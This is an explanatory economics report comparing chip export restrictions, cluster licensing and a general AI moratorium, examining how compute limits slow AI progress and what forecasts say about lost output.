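# Economic costs of chip export restrictions, cluster licensing and a general moratorium on AI development

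## What each of the three policies stops and what it leaves running

Artificial intelligence (AI) models run on specialised computer chips, and building the most capable models takes very large numbers of them. A government that wants to slow AI down, or to influence who gets it first, can act on the chips. It has three broad options. A chip export restriction forbids, or requires a licence for, selling advanced chips or remote access to them to named countries or buyers. Cluster licensing requires government permission for any cluster (a large group of AI chips linked to work on one task) or any training run above a set size. A general moratorium halts the development of more capable AI by everyone in a country or in the world, for a fixed or open period.

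All three policies cost money because each keeps someone from using computing power they would otherwise have used. How much a policy costs depends on which activities it stops, and that is hard to tell from its name.

### Compute and the work it does

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this total from FLOPS, with a capital S, which means operations per second. It cites two figures from regulatory proposals, 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run. A cluster running at the full 10²⁰ FLOPS would perform 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Slow memory and slow links between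 chips keep real clusters below their rated speed, so the run would take longer.

A rule can limit a cluster's computing speed, measured in FLOPS, or the total computation used in a training run, measured in FLOP. Under a speed limit, a developer with a cluster one tenth as large could stay well below the threshold and still complete the same training run in about twelve days.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use data-centre capacity for research, training and inference. Research consists largely of small experimental runs that test new methods. Training a single frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) can occupy tens of thousands of interconnected chips in one data centre. Inference is running the finished model for users. A size threshold would cover the large final training run but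 miss most of the small experiments that make it worth doing.

A rule that restricted training but not inference would still allow some progress in AI capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have improved results by letting finished models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer.

Chips and clusters attract regulators because they are physical, countable and controlled by few companies. Carollo and colleagues name a handful of American developers, which either build their own capacity or rent it from large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Officials can check a chip when it leaves the factory, when it changes hands, or when a customer rents time on it. Al Ramiah and colleagues also prefer compute to tests of a model's dangerous abilities as the trigger for a rule, because compute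 can be counted before training starts and tests may miss dangers nobody has thought of. They concede that the main weakness of a fixed compute threshold is that it goes out of date, as better methods steadily reduce the compute a given capability requires.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further on that weakness and argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released highly competitive models despite American controls. But the article acknowledges that the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Its argument therefore casts more doubt on how much AI progress a government prevents by removing a given amount of compute than on whether it can remove the compute.

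### Who is bound, what stops, what continues, and for how long

| | Chip export restriction | Cluster licensing | General moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Sellers of chips and of remote access, in their dealings with named countries or buyers | Anyone planning a cluster or training run above the threshold | Every developer in the country, or in the world |
| What stops | Sales and rentals to those buyers without a licence | Large projects that lack a permit | Development of more capable models |
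| What continues | Sales to everyone else, and the excluded buyers' work on other chips | Work below the threshold, and licensed work above it | Use of existing models, unless the rule covers inference too |
| How long it lasts | Until the government changes the rule | The length of a review for approved projects, indefinitely for refused ones | A fixed term, or until somebody lifts it |

According to Chatham House, President Trump scrapped his predecessor's broad chip rule in May 2025 and later relaxed export controls on Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips, with a 25 per cent tariff attached. The effect of banning such exports depends on whether other customers are waiting for the chips. Suppose Nvidia can supply 100 H200s and a Chinese company wants 20. If the government forbids the sale while other customers are waiting, they buy the 20, and the world has as much compute as before,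 but in different places. If nobody is waiting, Nvidia loses the sale and the 20 chips never get made. Conditions in 2026 look closer to the first case. Carollo and colleagues report surging prices for memory chips and other data-centre inputs, and expect demand to exceed production capacity for a time. Some chips may still reach the excluded buyer. Chatham House mentions alleged grey markets in Malaysia and Singapore, which are one form of leakage, meaning activity that escapes a restriction through smuggling, remote rental, substitution or relocation.

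Licensing delays large projects or limits their size. For example, a government might require permission for clusters above 50,000 chips when a developer wants to build one with 100,000. If the review takes six months and ends in approval, the cluster opens six months late, unless the developer applied early enough for the review to overlap with construction. If the regulator allows only 50,000 chips, the same training run takes roughly twice as long. A start-up with 2,000 chips doesn't need a licence. A rule based on cluster size would also cover a large data centre that only runs inference for customers, which a rule based on training runs would exempt.

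One proposal for a moratorium, the Compute Pause Button from Al Ramiah and colleagues, would temporarily halt the training of models beyond a compute threshold. A law firm that uses a finished model to search contracts could keep using it, and chips that would have trained the model's successor could serve more customers in the meantime. The proposal also lists hardware that restricts the deployment of models, and a government that switched this on would restrict the law firm's use too. The immediate cost of a moratorium therefore depends almost entirely on whether it covers deployment as well as training.

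If factories keep producing chips during a halt in AI development, compute accumulates and speeds progress once the halt ends. This is called the compute overhang. If only the leading country halts, its lead lasts no longer than the catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to match its capability.

The three policies lie on one scale. If the government never grants a licence, a licensing system is a moratorium on everything above its threshold, and a moratorium with exemptions is a licensing system. An export restriction that works through licences resembles cluster licensing for foreigners, with the threshold set at very few chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues treat the policies this way in practice, listing export controls, production quotas and licensing schemes as regulatory tools for a single pause. A policy's place on the scale depends on how many parties it binds, how low its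 threshold is, how often and how quickly officials approve applications, and how long the rule lasts. A licensing law costs little beyond paperwork if its threshold is above every planned cluster, but it could cost as much as a moratorium if the threshold is low and officials approve nothing.

A policy's reach can also change without anyone amending it. As chips get faster and cheaper, more users cross a fixed threshold, so the rule restricts more of the economy. Better methods also let developers build more capable models below the threshold, so the rule may provide less protection even as its economic cost rises.

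### Measuring a loss

Economists measure the cost of a policy against a baseline, which is the path the economy would have taken without the policy. How the gap changes over time matters as much as its size. A level loss leaves output lower by a fixed share, such as a permanent 1%. If the policy instead reduces annual growth, say from 2% to 1.9%, the result is a growth loss, which widens every year.

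| | Now | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100.0 | 121.9 | 181.1 |
| Level loss of 1% | 99.0 | 120.7 | 179.3 |
| Growth of 1.9% instead of 2% | 100.0 | 120.7 | 175.9 |

After ten years, both policies have reduced output by 1%. After thirty, the loss is 2.9% under the policy that slows growth and still 1% under the one that lowers the level of output. An estimate that covers only the first decade would not show this difference.

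Many restrictions would only postpone a gain. The cost of delay is the output lost because an AI capability arrives later than it otherwise would. If a new model would have raised output by 1% from year five, and a licence review holds it back until year six, the economy loses about 1.1 units in that year and then returns to the baseline. The loss grows only if the delay also slows later models.

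### The spending at stake in 2026

Large technology companies are spending on a scale with few precedents. Five of them plan as much as $828 billion of capital spending this year: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which includes the developer xAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Excluding SpaceX, the other four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

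These totals are only a rough measure of AI investment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, points out that Amazon also builds warehouses, and that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its gross property and equipment at the end of 2025. The totals also miss some AI investment, because a company that rents a data centre does not record the building as its own capital spending.

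*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) instead gives an economy-wide estimate, putting American spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), or roughly $840 billion a year. This nearly matches the five companies' total, but only by coincidence, because the two figures cover different things. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School expects the buildout to average 3.6% of GDP from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.2% for the railways between 1870 and 1890, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026).

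Much less of this money shows up in American output, because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys a $100 server from abroad, investment rises by $100, but the import is subtracted, so GDP doesn't change. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve economists' finding that AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and 0.14 points after. They found that it added 0.73 points after subtracting imports in the first quarter of 2026, when total growth was 2.1%.

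The offset was again at its strongest in the most recent quarter. The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, and stronger AI and software investment was part of the reason for an upward revision (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). But in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn calculates that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. The contrast with early 2026 is partly due to method. Chinn subtracts semiconductor imports, while Soto and colleagues leave them out and give imported computers a reduced weight because consumers buy some of them.

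Year-on-year figures smooth out the timing of deliveries. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley attributes 44% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 to investment in computers and software, or 36% after subtracting net imports. He puts AI's share at about a third because some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Some estimates for 2025 are lower. Capital Economics put the contribution at roughly 0.3 percentage points, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, and Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs called it "basically zero" in remarks that Gizmodo quoted.

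These accounting figures don't measure what a government would lose by stopping the buildout, because they have no baseline. Without the data centres, interest rates would have been lower and some of the money and labour would have gone into housing and other investment. Furman allows for this using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Assuming that companies import 75% of this excess, he finds GDP only about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been. Including the extra spending by shareholders encouraged by the boom's stock-market gains raises the figure to about 0.6%.

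This is also an effect on the level of GDP, not its growth rate. If the extra spending holds at 1.6% of GDP, the gain flattens out at about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If the boom and the stock gains both ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower the year after. Furman warns that this is one model and not definitive, but it is a better starting point for estimating what a policy would cost than a share of growth.

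Goldman Sachs, by contrast, argues that official statistics undercount investment in semiconductors. *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports the bank's forecast that AI investment will add 0.6 percentage points to American growth in 2027 with semiconductors included, and only 0.2 without them. Even the higher figure covers the building of data centres and excludes any productivity gains from the finished models, which Carollo and colleagues judge small so far but likely to become large.

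## How less compute turns into slower AI progress

Removing compute reduces an economy's future output only if it slows AI progress. Developers lose little time if they can replace the missing chips with better methods. Otherwise, they release every later model late, which delays whatever those models would have contributed to the economy.

Estimating the delay requires a measure of AI progress. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, uses the time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how many hours a person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best AI models doubled about every seven months.

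### A theory that ties progress to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to that trend if compute grew more slowly. They start from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms. Four times the compute and three times the efficiency give twelve times the effective compute. Researchers raise efficiency by running experiments, and experiments need compute too. With Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, E for experimental compute and A for efficiency, the theory is two equations:

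Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new improvements get harder to find. The rest follows in four steps.

1. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments push this rate up, and past improvements pull it down. It settles where efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. At recent growth rates, most of that adjustment takes months.
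2. If developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, effective compute grows 1 + λ/β times as fast as compute.
3. Time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Within the theory, that requires a 1% rise in effective compute to lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage every time. Whitfill and colleagues put that percentage at about 0.45.
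4. The growth of the time horizon is therefore a constant multiple of the growth of compute.

If compute growth halves, the time horizon of AI doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven. An AI that starts with one-hour tasks then reaches 3.3-hour tasks after two years, rather than 10.8-hour tasks, and takes another two years to reach 10.8 hours.

A one-off cut does much less damage. If a developer loses half its chips but then adds compute at the old rate, it follows the same path as before, delayed by the time its compute takes to double. OpenAI's compute has doubled roughly every seven months, growing at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizon. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly argues that because each step in capability requires multiplying compute, American developers could give up a large share of theirs and lose less ground than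 people expect.

The effect of a complete freeze is harder to estimate from the formula, which describes the long run and gives zero progress once compute stops growing. In practice, researchers would keep experimenting with the chips they had. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has risen about 3.5-fold a year, though their 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. As an illustration, take the central estimate and assume that research on the fixed stock of chips adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year (β = 1). Efficiency would then rise 3.5-fold over two years instead of more than twelvefold, and the time horizon would grow 1.8-fold instead of 10.8-fold.

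### What the evidence for the theory covers

To test whether returns to training compute are constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differed in compute but shared the same algorithms. The researchers measured Llama's time horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the others from benchmark scores. They then fitted one common slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained most of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

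The largest models fell somewhat short of the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same data, which left the biggest with too little for its size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

That is decent evidence for the link between training compute and task length, across about four orders of magnitude, but not for the link between experiments and better algorithms, because the test held algorithms fixed by design. The historical trends don't settle the matter either, because compute and research staff grew together throughout, so the record contains no slowdown to learn from. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard their results as decisive.

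The estimated slowdown changes under other assumptions. If human researchers also drive algorithmic progress, and hiring continues as before, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% rather than 50%. If returns to compute diminish, an assumption that fits the data slightly better, delays get longer.

The main forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, this milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. With diminishing returns, even the ability to do one-week tasks with 50% reliability arrives seven years late, compared with two years in the main forecast. AI models pass the easy milestones before the slowdown begins, so nearly all of the delay falls on the difficult ones. An estimate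 covering only the next two or three years would miss most of the delay.

### The trend since 2023 is faster

The seven-month doubling time is no longer current. METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons in January using more tasks. For AI models from 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or tenfold growth a year. The blog *AGI Progress Journal* gives METR's official February figure for models since 2023 as 123 days, with an interval of 100 to 149. Four months is a reasonable round number, though a dated one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

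With a doubling time of four months, two years bring a 64-fold gain. If halving compute growth still halved the rate of progress, the gain would be eightfold. But the faster trend is a problem for the theory that progress is proportional to compute growth. Under that theory, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four would require compute to have grown about 1.75 times as fast as before, but OpenAI's own projection shows it growing at about its historical rate until 2028.

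The compute used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which an AI learns to predict text, even fell for a time. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons. Continuing the earlier growth in pretraining would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP and tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. The main one was reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and learns from its scores. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that capabilities accelerated around the time developers adopted reinforcement learning more heavily and let their models reason at length before answering. One of its four measures, a set of coding problems that allowed few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

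The stall in pretraining shows that the size of the pretraining run is a poor guide to progress. It is weaker evidence about total compute, which kept growing as developers moved chips to reinforcement learning and experiments.

### The 2026 pretraining-loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published pretraining losses, which developers usually keep private. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly an AI predicts the next piece of unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

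*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, compared with one year at the new rate.

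Part of the contrast may come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* warns that the published numbers may not correct for this. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some earlier progress and make the bend look sharper. But OpenAI made the change in 2024, so it can't explain a drop in 2026.

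OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI made meaningful design contributions to the newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research together with the compute that had built up (a small case of compute overhang). On either account, more compute helped make the drop possible, and a limit on chips would have made it smaller. Nobody can say how much smaller without knowing the training compute behind each point on the curve.

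Loss also fails to capture much of a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared models' losses with their scores on a general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o3, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*).

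### AI that speeds up AI research

In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. They deliberately leave out the possibility that AI could speed up this progress by doing researchers' work, and they say their forecasts hold only until that happens.

AI may have started to speed up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Rodriguez's summary of the findings, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The 80% figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several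 plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that a doubling of speed without a compute bottleneck rules out the strongest claims that experiments limit progress. Davidson still thinks compute could become the bottleneck somewhat later.

Other evidence shows that efficiency can rise substantially without more chips, so far mostly through human work. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that when METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026, the best two improved on it by about 1% and 1.5%. A shortage of chips can also prompt developers to work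 on efficiency. The start-up Magic, which says it pursued efficiency because it lacked chips, matched the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, according to its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026).

AI research done by AI could remove the need for growing compute if the feedback loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms and these make better AI, is strong enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill, 2026) derives the condition for progress to accelerate with compute and staff held fixed: a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency must raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Below that threshold, progress with fixed compute continues but slows as ideas get harder to find. In the paper's calibration, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research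 productivity by at least 15%. The paper estimates that the actual increase per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and that it is rising. This estimate is based on reported gains for engineers and dates from September, before METR published its Anthropic findings.

Some of the measured efficiency gains might also disappear under a limit, because certain methods only help in large training runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it only 3.7-fold. They argue that the design work was valuable mainly because it made much larger runs possible, a benefit that a cap on run size would remove. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence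 explosion?*, expects the resulting overestimate of algorithmic progress to be small, because he thinks companies compare each new model with a recent one trained on only somewhat less compute.

### How much a compute limit would slow progress

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a policy that halved the growth of compute would slow AI progress by roughly a quarter to a half. Taking the earlier pace of progress as 1, the current pace is 2, with AI research contributing 0.8 of the increase and other causes 0.2. If only the earlier pace depends on compute, the policy cuts that part to 0.5 and the total to 1.5, a quarter below the current pace. If everything depends on compute, as in the theory of Whitfill and colleagues, the total falls to 1, half the current pace.

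For a policy that takes chips away, the figure is probably nearer to half, because AI agents that do research also run on chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. The median researcher surveyed would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. Researchers value these agents highly, but a developer short of chips has to choose between running experiments and running the agents that design them.

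If a cap on the size of training runs stopped training compute from growing while experimental compute grew as before, progress would slow by about half. Using an estimate for OpenAI of 0.95 for λ/β, the growth of effective compute would fall from 1.95 times the growth of compute to 0.95 times. This is an upper estimate of the slowdown from most real caps, because a cap has no effect until developers reach it. IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Lorica reports that Kaplan also warns that developers facing a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning and use the time to find better training methods.

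If the feedback loop passes the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues describe, neither estimate holds. Progress would then speed up even if compute stayed fixed, and a limit on compute would mainly have delayed the capabilities that developers reached before that point.

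## How slower AI progress turns into lost output

The output lost to a delay depends on how much AI would have added. Forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points to about 30. Most of the difference comes from how much of today's work AI can take over and whether it also does the research that makes economies grow.

### Forecasts that count tasks

The low forecasts treat AI as a way to do existing work more cheaply. They estimate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, with one multiplication:

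TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The best-known version is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) sets out his inputs. AI could help with 20% of tasks in the American economy, and companies would find it profitable for 23% of those within ten years, so it affects 4.6% of all tasks. It cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Acemoglu's result implies that labour makes up a little under 60% of their cost, so total costs fall by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Higher productivity also attracts investment, which raises his estimate of the GDP gain to between 0.93% and 1.56% over ten years, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

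According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula but read the evidence on each input more generously, and get a median of 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expects AI to add 0.2 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth, depending on how fast companies adopt it and how capable it becomes. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) puts the top of that range at $416 billion after one year in an American economy of about $32 trillion. Goldman Sachs forecasts about 1.5 points a year for ten years once most businesses use AI.

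Gains of this kind eventually run out, because once companies have handed over the tasks that AI does well, they have nothing further to save. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, forecasts that AI's contribution to growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade. It expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075.

The inputs also go out of date quickly. Acemoglu's estimate of the share of tasks exposed to AI comes from a 2023 study of what GPT-4 could do. But doubling both that share and the cost saving would raise his estimate of the ten-year TFP gain to only about 3%. A limit on new development would also leave much of that gain in place, because companies can get it from existing models. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

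### Forecasts in which AI also does research

In the long run, economies grow by finding new ideas. A common model uses the same form of equation as the one for algorithmic efficiency in the previous section. Researchers replace experimental compute, and the technology of the whole economy replaces algorithms. Technology therefore ends up growing λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The number of human researchers can't grow much faster than the population for long, but the number of AI researchers grows as fast as companies add chips or use them more efficiently. If λ/β is 1, raising the growth of the research workforce from 1% a year to 10% raises technological growth from 1% to 10%. The extra output pays for more chips, which run more AI researchers.

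More capable AI can't sustain exponential growth on its own, because without efficiency gains, a given stock of chips runs a fixed number of automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likens these gains to population growth among AI workers. In these growth models, a limit on compute therefore limits the research workforce.

Tasks that AI can't do also hold growth back. How much depends on how well one task can substitute for another. For example, under the default setting in GATE, an economic model described below, the economy's effective labour rises about 2.5-fold and then stops if AI does 30% of tasks in unlimited quantity and the displaced workers move to the other 70%. If AI does 70% of tasks, effective labour rises about 21-fold. Partial automation therefore produces a large but finite jump, which would still look like explosive growth if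 it happened within a few years.

Economists disagree about how long the last unautomated tasks will limit growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti conclude that growth explodes only once every such bottleneck is gone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck will be people checking AI's work, which could hold back growth even if AI did 99% of everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, provided automation advances fast enough.

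Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek combine both kinds of gain in one forecast. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. These workers account for about 60% of the economy, so output rises 18% over ten years. The three economists then add one percentage point to annual growth permanently, because the same workers also innovate faster.

### What forecasters expect

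The results in Cunningham's collection of forecasts depend largely on the assumptions. Korinek and Donghyun Suh, for example, model a scenario in which AI becomes able to do every task within 20 years. The forecasts variously measure total factor productivity, labour productivity and GDP, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Forecast | What AI adds to annual growth | Assumption that matters most |
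|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | about 0.1 points | Companies profitably use AI for under 5% of tasks |
| Penn Wharton | 0.2 points at the peak | Adoption takes decades, with no new products |
| OECD | 0.2 to 1.3 points | Speed of adoption |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 to 1.3 points | Larger task-level gains, or a repeat of electricity |
| Goldman Sachs | about 1.5 points | AI can do up to a quarter of current work |
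| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 points | Innovation speeds up for good |
| Korinek and Suh | total growth of about 18% | AI does all tasks within 20 years |
| GATE | total growth of about 30% | Compute eventually automates everything |

Wachter infers future growth from what companies are spending on AI. If those companies at least break even on their latest investments, productivity will soon rise by a factor of about 2.7. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the companies have judged their investments.

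Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are advancing extremely fast but consider GDP growth above 10% extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, because new technology takes a long and variable time to affect GDP. They think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested 10–15%.

The most detailed survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found more cautious expectations. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it polled 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median economist expected American growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Official and private forecasts that make no special allowance for AI are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the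 long run.

The survey also asked about a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. In that scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, with a range from 1% to 7%, and the median AI professional expected 5.3%. These forecasts are about one percentage point above the economists' central forecast and more than two points above the AI professionals'.

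Karger and colleagues found that economists' long-run disagreement came mostly from differing views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Knowing exactly how much a policy slowed AI would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about the policy's cost. Cunningham had argued instead that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues' sample is small because only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, though they reweighted the economists' answers to correct for this.

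Their survey also predates most of this year's advances. In a later Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54% expected AI to bring significant productivity gains to many or almost all G20 economies within a decade, according to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*.

### RAND's comparison of assistive and autonomous AI

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates the economic cost of giving up autonomous AI altogether. It simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme scenarios. In Tool World, AI helps people but never works independently. In Agent World, AI agents do any job at least as well as a person, and companies run as many agents as their chips allow.

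The economy produces output from capital, technology and labour. In Agent World, each agent counts as one to ten workers or one to twenty researchers. The number of agents equals the stock of computing hardware multiplied by a conversion rate. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on that hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year. From a takeoff year between 2026 and 2030, agents can also help create more agents, so their number can grow faster than the hardware stock. In Tool World, AI only makes human researchers 10% to 90% more productive.

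Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with random values from these ranges.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045, without AI = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. A few extreme runs account for much of the difference in GDP. After 20 years of growth at its median rate, Agent World's economy is about 1.65 times the size of Tool World's, but the mean ratio is 3.6. Tool World did better in 2% of runs, because the agents in those runs were inefficient and short of compute.

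The conversion rate from compute to agents had the largest effect on the gap, but spending on computing hardware and the agents' research productivity were also important. A policy that limits compute directly affects hardware spending. But nobody knows the conversion rate even roughly, and the highest value in Sytsma's range is 1,000 times the lowest.

The gains also came mostly at high levels of automation. Growth barely improved when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers. When they made up at least 90%, annual growth was far higher by 2045, although the study variously gives the difference as more than 15, 25 and 30 percentage points.

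Sytsma then estimates the value of the takeoff coming one year earlier. The estimates are present values, expressed as multiples of 2025 GDP, so distant gains count for less.

| Discount rate | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 |
| 8% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 12% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

At 8%, each month is worth about 5% of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States. These values overstate AI's contribution because Sytsma's method moves the whole economy forward a year, including growth that would have happened anyway. The same method gives about 0.2 at the 8% rate, a third of the median, when applied to an economy that grows 1.8% a year without AI.

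Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its lower output until 2045, according to the study. The lower figure is for a more risk-averse government.

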